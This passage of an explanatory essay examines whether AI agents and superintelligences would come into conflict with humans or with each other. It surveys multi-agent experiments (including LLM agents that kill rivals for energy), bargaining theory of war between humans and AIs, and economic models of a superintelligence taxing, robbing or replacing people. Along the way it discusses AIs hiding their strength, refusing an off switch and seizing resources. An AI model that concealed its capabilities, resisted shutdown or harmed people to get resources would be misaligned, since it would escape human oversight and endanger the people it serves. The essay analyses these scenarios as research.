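Harris and Suo next used a maze with 31 open squares, and tried it with and without a rule that the agents can't occupy the same square. Their short-sighted agents, with *γ* = 0.1, cared mostly about the next step. Their far-sighted agents had *γ* = 0.99, so points a hundred steps away still counted for 37 per cent of their value. The goals were independent throughout, and the correlations between the agents' POWER were:

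| | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Physical contact made the short-sighted agents less opposed. When they stand next to each other, each blocks one of the other's moves, so both do better if they keep apart. In one position beside the AI, adding physical contact lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. The far-sighted agents have the same reason to keep apart, but for the AI it is outweighed by the new option of trapping the human in a dead end at the top right of the maze. The AI's POWER is highest when it is well placed to do this. Harris and Suo noticed that signs of this option appeared rather suddenly as they raised *γ* above about 0.9.

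Being in each other's way can give two agents a common interest as well as a reason for conflict. The captains of two ships in a narrow channel both want to avoid a collision, even if one would also like to keep the other's ship in port.

### A human who can't learn

A human who could learn would probably stay out of that dead end, or at least leave when the AI approached. Harris and Suo's human keeps following a policy it learned when the AI moved at random, so it can't take precautions, retaliate or make itself useful. They chose this deliberately to model a world that a powerful AI already dominates, and they say the model is much less suitable for the period before that. It is also a poor model of several superintelligences of similar strength, because each would respond to what the others did.

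The agents also can't talk or make agreements. If the human and the AI in the room with two lamps could agree to choose whichever combination had the highest total score, each would get 0.71 on average, compared with 0.62 for the human and 0.67 for the AI when they chose separately. Both would gain on average, even though their goals are unrelated and the extra lamp had set them at odds. A negative correlation means that the situations one agent likes tend to be bad for the other, but we can't infer from it what they could achieve by bargaining.

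The model also assumes that the AI knows the human's policy perfectly, so it can't represent conflict caused by uncertainty about another agent's plans. Two builders who want the same house but aren't sure of each other's plans might each guard their own tools in case the other makes a mistake. The model's result that agents with the same goal never conflict may therefore be too optimistic.

Harris and Suo also asked how similar the goals had to be before the agents' POWER stopped being negatively correlated, and found that a correlation of about 0.2 between the goals was enough. They produced this correlation by giving the agents identical goals one time in five and independent goals the other four times. Each state's POWER is therefore a weighted average of its values in those two cases, so the two cases determine the whole curve relating goal correlation to POWER correlation. Agents that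 agreed about a fifth of what mattered to them might behave quite differently, and Harris and Suo say that the curve depends strongly on how they mixed the goals.

They describe their results as examples, not a systematic study, and report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. The examples show that agents with unrelated goals can be at odds without any hostility, but not how often this would happen, because every agent in them has a random preference about every joint state. Random preferences would almost never produce an agent that wanted one square for itself and was indifferent to everything else.

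### Two pickers in an orchard

In other experiments, all the agents learn, and they share a resource that can run short. In the best-known early example, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained pairs of agents by trial and error on a game called Gathering. An agent gets one point for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a while. Agents can also fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for a set time after two hits. Hitting a rival earns no points, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself.

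After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than a single agent could pick them, there was no shortage to compete over, so even the most far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack.

The agents can also cause the shortage. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes a related experiment in which apples stayed plentiful while the agents were inexperienced. As the agents got better at gathering, the supply dropped sharply, and it became worthwhile to knock out a rival to get the remaining apples. This became more common as learning continued. Someone who watched only the early games would have seen no competition, so present abundance is weak evidence that agents whose abilities are still growing will not become rivals.

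In both games the agents want the same apples, so neither shows whether unrelated goals would lead to rivalry. Few experiments give agents different wants, but *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) introduced a game called Apple-Pear, in which one agent gets 1 point for an apple and half a point for a pear, and the other has the opposite tastes. If there is one of each fruit, both agents can have their favourite. Knocking out the other would add only half a point, whereas an agent splitting two apples with a rival who had the same tastes could gain a full point. Different tastes weaken the motive for attack here, but it would disappear only if neither agent had any use for the other's favourite fruit.

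### A lake and a battery

Language models have already learned habits from human writing, so researchers can test them without training them on the game. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave groups of five models a simulated lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the models privately chose their catches and then discussed them. The remaining fish doubled, up to a limit of 100 tons, but the stock collapsed if fewer than 5 tons were left. Other versions replaced the fish with pasture or clean water.

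In a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, five fishermen sharing a lake can each take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. Each would catch 120 tons in a year, compared with 20 tons if they emptied the lake at once, so even a selfish agent should want the lake to last. Yet most of the 15 language models tested never kept a resource going for the full 12 months, and several exhausted it in the first month. The most successful, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full period in 53 per cent of runs.

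Discussion reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Asking the models to consider what would happen if everyone did the same also helped. Adding a newcomer that pursued only its own profit lowered GPT-4o's success rate to 33 per cent, though in one run the others persuaded it to catch less. The groups started with enough fish and everyone could have had more, so their losses were conflict in the sense used here.

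In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) varied scarcity more directly. They gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve that refilled itself, fastest when it was partly full. Separate runs used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each copy was responsible for keeping its own electricity supply going and couldn't communicate with the others. Demand stayed the same between conditions, and only the refill rate changed.

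All three models preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that rate, all three overdrew the reserve and left themselves with less energy later. In the 20 per cent condition, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill rate, so they generally seem to have asked for about as much as they wanted, although they could have cut their use or drawn on private batteries.

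Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that four perfectly selfish agents would keep the reserve going if they cared enough about the future. The models behaved more like impatient agents, so selfishness alone does not explain their failure. A patient superintelligence might avoid this mistake without being any kinder, but it would still have to trust the others to avoid it too.

### Twenty units of energy

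Scarcity seems to have had a stronger effect in the simulation described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). Language models were placed on a grid where moving and waiting used up energy, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could find energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy, and nobody told them to survive. Where energy was plentiful, many reproduced and shared.

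In the harshest test, two copies of a model started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude-3.5-Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. Since waiting uses one unit per step, even an agent that killed the other could delay its own death by only about 20 steps.

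When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 per cent to 17 per cent. The published averages and spreads fit six trials per model, which would mean that attacks fell from five to one. Masumori and Ikegami see evidence of genuine survival instincts in their results, but behaviour that depends so much on one sentence may be closer to a prediction about what kind of story the model is in. The instructions also stated that an agent could "attack and kill" others for their energy, although different wordings gave similar results in preliminary tests.

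Agents with openly competitive goals don't always turn to violence when resources are short. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small models used up energy from a budget with every word they generated, and could refill it by answering exam questions. A model with no energy left shut down until another donated some. In one condition, each model's goal was to maximise its own energy. The models rarely sabotaged others, even when doing so took little energy, though some of the advice they gave one another was self-serving. In the other condition, the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, and models gave energy to revive others, sometimes shutting themselves down as a result. The need for energy was the same in both conditions, so changing the final goal was enough to turn possible rivals into donors.

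Shortage may also encourage subtler misconduct. In simulated trading, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that the odds of an agent sending a misaligned message were 58 per cent higher when its stock was low. When two other language models each judged the messages, the increases were only 31 and 36 per cent, which could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the agents were misleading others to get supplies or just checking their facts less carefully.

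### Whether greater ability makes rivalry worse

Greater capability had opposite effects on rivalry in two experimental games. In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues also tested a hunting game called Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, and there larger networks made agents more cooperative. They argue that larger networks help agents learn whichever strategy is more complicated. Aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting in a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. If they are right, the effect of greater capability on superintelligences would depend on whether attack or cooperation is more complicated for them, which we don't know.

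Results from language models are also inconsistent. The strongest models did best at preserving the lake, but in the test with 20 units of energy, GPT-4o attacked often and the newer GPT-4.1 never did.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) argues that whether agents with unrelated goals become rivals depends on scarcity. In the study, seven agents, each a small language model, repeatedly predicted how many of them would try to use a shared resource. A separate program turned each prediction into a weighted coin toss that decided whether the agent tried. Groups of varied models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than agents that simply tossed coins when it could serve fewer than about half the group, and less often when it could serve more.

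However, Johnson's simple agents had a large advantage. He built them to try for the resource at exactly the rate that matched its capacity, which the other agents didn't know. His scoring also gives a point to agents that stay away from an overloaded resource. When only one agent could be served, the resource was overloaded 92 per cent of the time, and the agents that did best were mostly those that stayed away. The game is therefore more like avoiding a crowd than fighting over something scarce. It shows that cleverer individuals can make a group worse off, but it is little evidence of whether they would seize what others need.

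Whether a resource is plentiful also depends on the agents' abilities. The agents in Gathering stopped attacking when apples grew faster than they could pick them, even though every extra apple was still worth a point. If one agent could pick ten times as fast, the same orchard might be too small for two. But if that agent wanted only one apple a day, its extra speed would make no difference to its neighbour.

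## Whether rivals fight, trade or divide

If two pickers want more apples than their orchard grows, they can fight, one can pay the other for apples, or they can agree on who gets which trees. Most of the theory about which of these happens is about states, and it starts from the puzzle of why they go to war. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree in advance on whatever division the war would lead to. War is therefore conflict in the sense used here, and rivals should want to avoid it whatever their goals are.

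### What a war is worth

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a lottery that both sides pay to enter. Suppose A and B want the same prize and can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and otherwise B wins it. Fighting costs A the equivalent of a share *c*(A) of the prize, and costs B a share *c*(B). A can therefore expect *p* − *c*(A) from a war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*(B). An agreement that gives A a share *x* is better than war for both if:

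*p* − *c*(A) < *x* < *p* + *c*(B)

If A would win a war against B with probability 0.6, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, A can expect 0.5 from a war and B 0.3. Both sides then prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

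An outsider can work this out without knowing what either side wants the prize for. But how much each side values the prize still matters, because Fearon measures the costs of war as a fraction of that value. If A would lose ten ships in a war and values the prize at a hundred ships, *c*(A) is 0.1. If A values it at only twenty ships, *c*(A) is 0.5, and A will settle for much less.

The result requires that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the two can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that many disputes fail the second condition. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, but the princes could in principle have taken turns. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when nobody can divide the prize. In the example above, a weighted coin that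 gave A the prize six times out of ten would be as good as a war for both sides, without the destruction. But the loser might then prefer to fight rather than accept the result.

If there is nearly always a deal that both sides prefer to war, something must stop rivals who fight from finding or keeping it. Fearon finds two main obstacles that could stop even perfectly rational states. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and neither can make a promise that the other has reason to believe. Both obstacles depend more on what the rivals can do, now or later, than on what they want.

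### Disagreeing about who would win

Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is 0.5. Fighting still costs each side 0.1. A won't accept less than 0.7 of the prize, and B won't let A have more than 0.6. No share satisfies both, so they fight, although at least one of them is wrong about the odds. In general, mutual optimism rules out a deal when their estimates differ by more than the total cost of fighting. Here they differ by 0.3, and the total cost is 0.2.

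Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces such disagreements to private information. Each side can get a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so the two can't resolve a disagreement simply by telling each other what they know. Telling the truth can also be dangerous. Before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, many Russians thought little of the Japanese army, and Fearon cites a historian who suggests that Japanese secrecy was partly responsible. Japan could have corrected them by explaining how it planned to win, but this would have made the plan less likely to work.

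The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's theory to humans and AIs that have conflicting goals and roughly equal power. He thinks the two sides would find it unusually hard to estimate who would win. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's odds of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Biological weapons might not harm machines, and the two sides might fight over access to information, which has little precedent.

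Goldstein recognises that this isn't enough for his conclusion. If a war is equally hard for both sides to predict, they might agree that the odds are about even and make a deal. He expects them to disagree because they might analyse the same evidence differently, and because many humans might assume that machines would always be docile. Suppose that humans put the AIs' chance of winning at zero, the AIs put it at 0.3, and each side expects to lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. The humans would offer at most 0.1 of the prize and the AIs would demand at least 0.2, so even this fairly modest disagreement would rule out a deal.

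One side might also know more than the other. An AI could read a great deal about human armies, while humans might be unable to tell what the AI could do. Revealing its strength might win the AI a better deal, but a weak but fast-growing AI would have a reason to look weaker than it was, to avoid being attacked before it had finished growing.

Bluffing can lead to fighting over things neither side values much. Fearon notes that a state may refuse a minor concession for fear that others will conclude it dislikes fighting, and that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose to show that it is hard to subjugate. A superintelligence with several rivals might similarly defend a worthless asteroid to protect its reputation.

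### A promise that nobody can rely on

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose A and its rival are competing for two harvests, one this decade and one next. A war now would decide who gets both and would cost each side a tenth of one harvest. Without a war now, they will bargain again next decade, when A will be much stronger and would win a war with probability 0.9.

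B would then expect nothing from fighting, since its one-in-ten chance of the harvest would only just cover the cost. A could therefore demand the whole second harvest. Whether B attacks now depends on its present chances:

| A's chance of winning now | B's expected harvests if it fights now | Most B can get by keeping the peace | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | Accepts a large enough share of the first harvest |
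| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 | Attacks, even if A offers the whole first harvest |

In the second case, both would prefer a certain division to war. If B got 0.7 of each harvest, it would have 1.4 in total instead of 1.3, and A would have 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it could expect from the war. But in ten years A would have strong reason to demand more. B knows this, and attacks because A cannot commit itself to keeping the agreement.

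Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it fears that A will attack it later. B will attack even if the two sides understand each other perfectly, agree about their relative strength and both dislike war.

His own version of the model has a harvest every year for ever. If a harvest next year is worth *δ* times as much as one now, and A's chance of winning jumps from *p*₁ this year to *p*₂ in all later years, then B attacks when:

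*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(B) · (1 − *δ*)²

If *δ* is 0.9 and the jump is again from 0.6 to 0.9, the left side is 0.21 and the right side is only 0.001, so B attacks. A could compensate B for this jump when there were only two harvests, but now even this year's whole harvest can't make up for a smaller share of all the later ones. The problem could therefore be worse for superintelligences than for human leaders, because agents that expect to last for millions of years have more to lose in the future.

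Goldstein thinks AIs would be an extreme case of a rising power. They tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire an ability suddenly, and they might eventually improve themselves. He worries most about sudden jumps, because rivals can often keep renegotiating when power shifts gradually. But his evidence for jumps comes from tests of language models, and a system that suddenly learns to do arithmetic may not be much better at fighting. Self-improvement, if fast enough, is a stronger reason to worry.

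Some agreements would shift power between the parties. Israel and Syria could hardly split the Golan Heights in 1967, because whoever held the high ground would be better placed to take the rest. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to face the same difficulty over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off switch. An AI that accepts the switch has less power to resist the next demand, and humans who allow a little self-improvement face a slightly stronger AI in the next negotiation. Powell groups such bargains with preventive wars, because large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to fail in both cases.

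An advantage from striking first can also make a promise worthless. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the resource by fighting. A will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.65, and B only if A gets no more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. In July 1914, European leaders thought attack had a large advantage, but they didn't reason that somebody was bound to strike first whatever they agreed. He thinks such advantages mostly make other problems harder to solve by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept. They might matter more between agents that could disable each other's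 computers in a few seconds, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence's defences would be that weak.

The rising side may avoid being attacked if it can give up some of its future strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory let others gain some too, and Fearon interprets this as an example. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI. A cap would work only if both sides could check that the AIs were obeying it and neither could gain much by secretly breaking it.

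Humans might be unable to make a credible promise even when they were the weaker side. For example, Soares fears that people would build a second superintelligence, and even if they promised not to, they could later change their minds. But one commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* said that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what the person's own body needs. If that is right, a superintelligence could let people live and make sure they kept the promise, instead of relying on it.

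### Keeping a war small

Rivals that fight still have something to bargain over, because a limited war does less damage than a total one. Goldstein models the choice of whether to hold back as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same.

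Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by stopping at an obvious line, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, where each could expect the other to stop too. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would have few such lines. AIs might have no civilians or cities that humans could agree to spare in return for the safety of their own. AIs' data centres might also be inside human cities, so that humans couldn't attack the data centres without endangering the cities.

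Goldstein suggests deliberately creating some symmetry, for example by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers. Both sides would then have something to lose. But a territory would also give the AIs a place to build power stations and weapons, so the offer could cause the kind of power shift he warns about elsewhere in the paper.

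### When fighting is no longer a threat

The most that B can get by threatening to fight is 1 − *p* + *c*(A), which is its chance of winning plus the damage it can do to A. If a superintelligence would beat humanity with probability 0.999 and expected to lose a thousandth of the prize in the fight, humans could hold out for 0.2 per cent of the prize. As the superintelligence became stronger, both terms would shrink towards zero. Goldstein excludes this case from his paper because bargaining theory doesn't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when humans step on anthills. But the formula still gives humans a share, and a very small share of a very large prize may be all they need for a while. Eventually, they would have to rely on the superintelligence's kindness or on being useful to it.

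The hope that humans would be useful to a superintelligence often rests on comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous. Under this principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a superintelligence can make 100 chips or 20 pumps in an hour, and a human can make one chip or two pumps. To make a pump, the superintelligence gives up five chips, while the human gives up only half a chip.

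If the human makes two pumps in an hour and trades them for two chips each, the human ends up with four chips instead of one. The superintelligence would have had to give up ten chips to make those pumps itself, so it gains six by trading four for them. This doesn't depend on how large the gap in ability is. If the superintelligence became a thousand times better at making both things, it would still have to give up five chips to make a pump, so it would still gain by trading.

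Yudkowsky accepts all this but denies that it would keep humans alive. The arithmetic compares only trading with leaving each other alone, and both parties survive in either case. A superintelligence might also be able to take what the human needs to survive. Suppose the human needs a field to live on, and the superintelligence could cover it with machines that make 50 chips an hour. It would gain six chips an hour by trading and 50 by taking the field. Even if the human handed over both pumps for nothing, they would be worth only ten chips an hour.

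Yudkowsky gives the example of the European settlement of the Americas. Trade with the people who lived there was often profitable, but the settlers could also want their land, and its value to the settlers didn't depend on how productive its owners were. Soares extends the argument to human bodies in *But why would the AI kill us?* A sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners, or into machines that didn't need to be paid.

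The objection shows that gains from trade are not enough, but not that taking the field would be worthwhile. That depends on how much the superintelligence would gain from the field and how much it would lose by seizing it. If it already has so many fields that another adds almost nothing, a few cheap pumps might be worth more. Comparative advantage doesn't settle this, because it concerns the relative costs of two kinds of work, and the dispute is about the value of the land.

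### A market for theft

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) argues that even a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans and can take whatever it wants might choose not to take everything. His example is a paperclip maker that needs human-owned zinc. If human governments could punish theft and would be better off punishing it than tolerating it, the superintelligence would buy the zinc. Thompson then considers three progressively worse situations without that protection.

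In the first, the local superintelligence is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals nearby. Humans can respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production into a rival's territory. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which each superintelligence takes less than it could so that the humans will stay. This assumes that the humans can leave and that at least one rival would take less from them. The market would disappear if the superintelligences agreed not to compete for humans.

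In the second, a single superintelligence rules everywhere and the humans are trapped. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to stay has a reason to leave people enough to go on producing. Suppose the superintelligence can tax humans at 50 units of zinc a year for ever. Or it can seize everything, which yields 100 units in the first year but only 20 a year afterwards, because people who expect to be robbed have little reason to work. If next year's zinc is worth *δ* times as much to it as this year's, taxing is better when:

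*δ* ≥ (100 − 50) / (100 − 20) = 0.625

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to rule as what he calls a "rational autocrat", since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might even limit its own power to tax so that humans have a reason to invest. He admits that this could amount to slavery, but argues that an owner who wanted the most output over the long run would give its slaves food, education and medical care.

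In the third situation, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, so it has no lasting interest in human production. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Before the superintelligence arrives, humans make only enough to live on, so there is almost nothing to steal. If it wants more, it has to pay first and wait for them to produce the zinc. It will do so if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth more to it than ignoring the humans and looking elsewhere. If the zinc would be worth 30 units on delivery and ignoring the humans is worth 20, it pays as long as the discount factor *δ* is at least two thirds.

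In the model, humans always deliver, but breaking their promise saves them no effort and brings a small punishment. Real workers who had already been paid would save effort by not delivering. They would also all have to refuse to produce a surplus beforehand, because anyone who had one would be worth robbing. The superintelligence might be able to force people to work, in which case refusing would protect them only if they could hold out longer than it could.

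Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, unrestrained theft, would benefit the superintelligence only if humans cannot impose credible punishments, they have nowhere to flee, and the superintelligence cares little about the future.

### What humans make

All three protections assume that humans produce something the superintelligence wants and can't get more easily without them. Nobody competes for taxpayers who produce nothing, and threatening to stop work gives people no leverage if a machine can do the job.

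Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. He argues that even if a superintelligence could mine zinc better than we can, its attention might be more valuable elsewhere, such as in designing spacecraft, so it would leave the mining to us. But a superintelligence could build simple machines to do the mining without using much of its own attention. To be worth using instead of humans, the machines would only have to produce more from the same land and energy.

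This possibility can reverse the effect of patience. Keep the earlier figures, but let the superintelligence also seize everything and then spend 200 units replacing the humans with machines. It is down 100 units in the first year, since it seizes 100 and spends 200. The machines then bring in 60 units a year, slightly more than the tax. The total present value of each policy is:

| Value of next year's zinc compared with this year's (*δ*) | Tax humans | Seize everything and leave | Seize everything and install machines |
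|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | **120** | −40 |
| 0.9 | **500** | 280 | 440 |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 2,080 | **5,840** |

As Thompson says, a very impatient superintelligence robs humans and a moderately patient one taxes them. But the most patient one replaces them with machines, because it is willing to wait until the machines produce more than they took to build. If machines brought in less than the tax, patience would protect humans, as it does in Thompson's model. The result therefore depends on the superintelligence's abilities, specifically whether it could get our work done for less than it takes to keep us.

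Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that humans might bribe it to stop. But if it needed nothing they could provide, it would have no more reason to accept a bribe than to steal from them, so it is hard to see what they could offer.

The assumption would probably hold at first, while humans ran the mines, power stations and chip factories that a new superintelligence depended on. It could hold for longer if the superintelligence wanted something only humans could supply, such as genuine human handwriting, but we couldn't count on it having such a goal. Otherwise, humans' bargaining position would weaken as the superintelligence built its own industry, and both sides would know this. Humans would then be in B's position with the two harvests. They could strike a good bargain while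 the superintelligence needed them, but it might have no reason to honour the bargain afterwards.

### Bargains between superintelligences

Superintelligences that faced one another would have the same two problems, but might be better able to solve them. Human leaders can't prove they are sincere by showing each other their thoughts, but programs can in principle read each other's code. Game theorists have studied this possibility in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose each player must submit a program that can read its opponent's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and betrays it otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different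 one, because the other player's program would then betray it.

An exact match is too strict a requirement for independently built superintelligences, which would need one that tolerated differences. They would also have to know that the code they had read was the code that was running. A rival might display an honest program on one computer and keep a less honest one on another planet. An inspection would also have to cover factories and weapons, which might reveal weaknesses that made an attack more likely to succeed. Two superintelligences could perhaps avoid this by jointly building a machine that inspected both of them, reported their odds in a fight and then erased everything else it had learned. Each would have to trust the machine, but checking one jointly designed machine might be easier than checking a rival civilisation.

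Another idea is for the rivals to merge their goals, by building a new agent that pursues a combination of them and handing everything over to it. This would deal with the broken promise directly, because neither would be left to grow stronger and demand more. But they would have to choose the combination carefully. Suppose A and B each value every part of the prize equally, and they build an agent that maximises a weighted average of their shares:

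0.6 · *x* + 0.4 · (1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2 · *x*

This is largest when *x* is 1, so the new agent gives A everything, although the weights look like a fair reflection of A's chance of winning. B would do better to fight. A rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed avoids this by maximising the product of what the two sides gain compared with having no deal. If no deal means war, which is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, the agent maximises:

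(*x* − 0.5) · (0.7 − *x*)

This is largest when *x* is 0.6, which leaves each side 0.1 better off than if they had fought. But the rivals can apply the rule only if they agree on what war would be worth, so they would first have to settle any disagreement about their strength. Each might also keep a secret reserve in case the new agent turned out badly, and a large enough reserve would bring back the original rivalry.

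Greater intelligence might make rivals better at detecting lies, but it would also make them better at telling them, and a solar system's planets and asteroids offer many places to hide a factory. If each rival could improve itself quickly, an inspection might also be out of date by the time it was finished. We don't know whether detection or deception would improve faster, so we can't assume that more intelligent rivals would fight less. Similar designs might make checking easier, since an agent that understood its own reasoning would understand much of a near-copy's. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs to make it harder for them to act together against humans, but the same differences could make it harder for them to keep the peace with each other.

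Such a peace might or might not benefit humans. Superintelligences that relied on property rights among themselves might extend them to humans to avoid setting a bad example. Most societies don't seize the savings of people who are too old to work, partly because younger people expect to grow old, and a superintelligence that expected newer ones to overtake it might want similar protection. But these rights could also cover only superintelligences, just as European settlers often respected one another's property while taking land from the people who already lived there. Two superintelligences that agreed to split the Sun's light sixty to forty would avoid a war that might have killed everyone on Earth, but the Earth would still freeze unless they left it some of the light.
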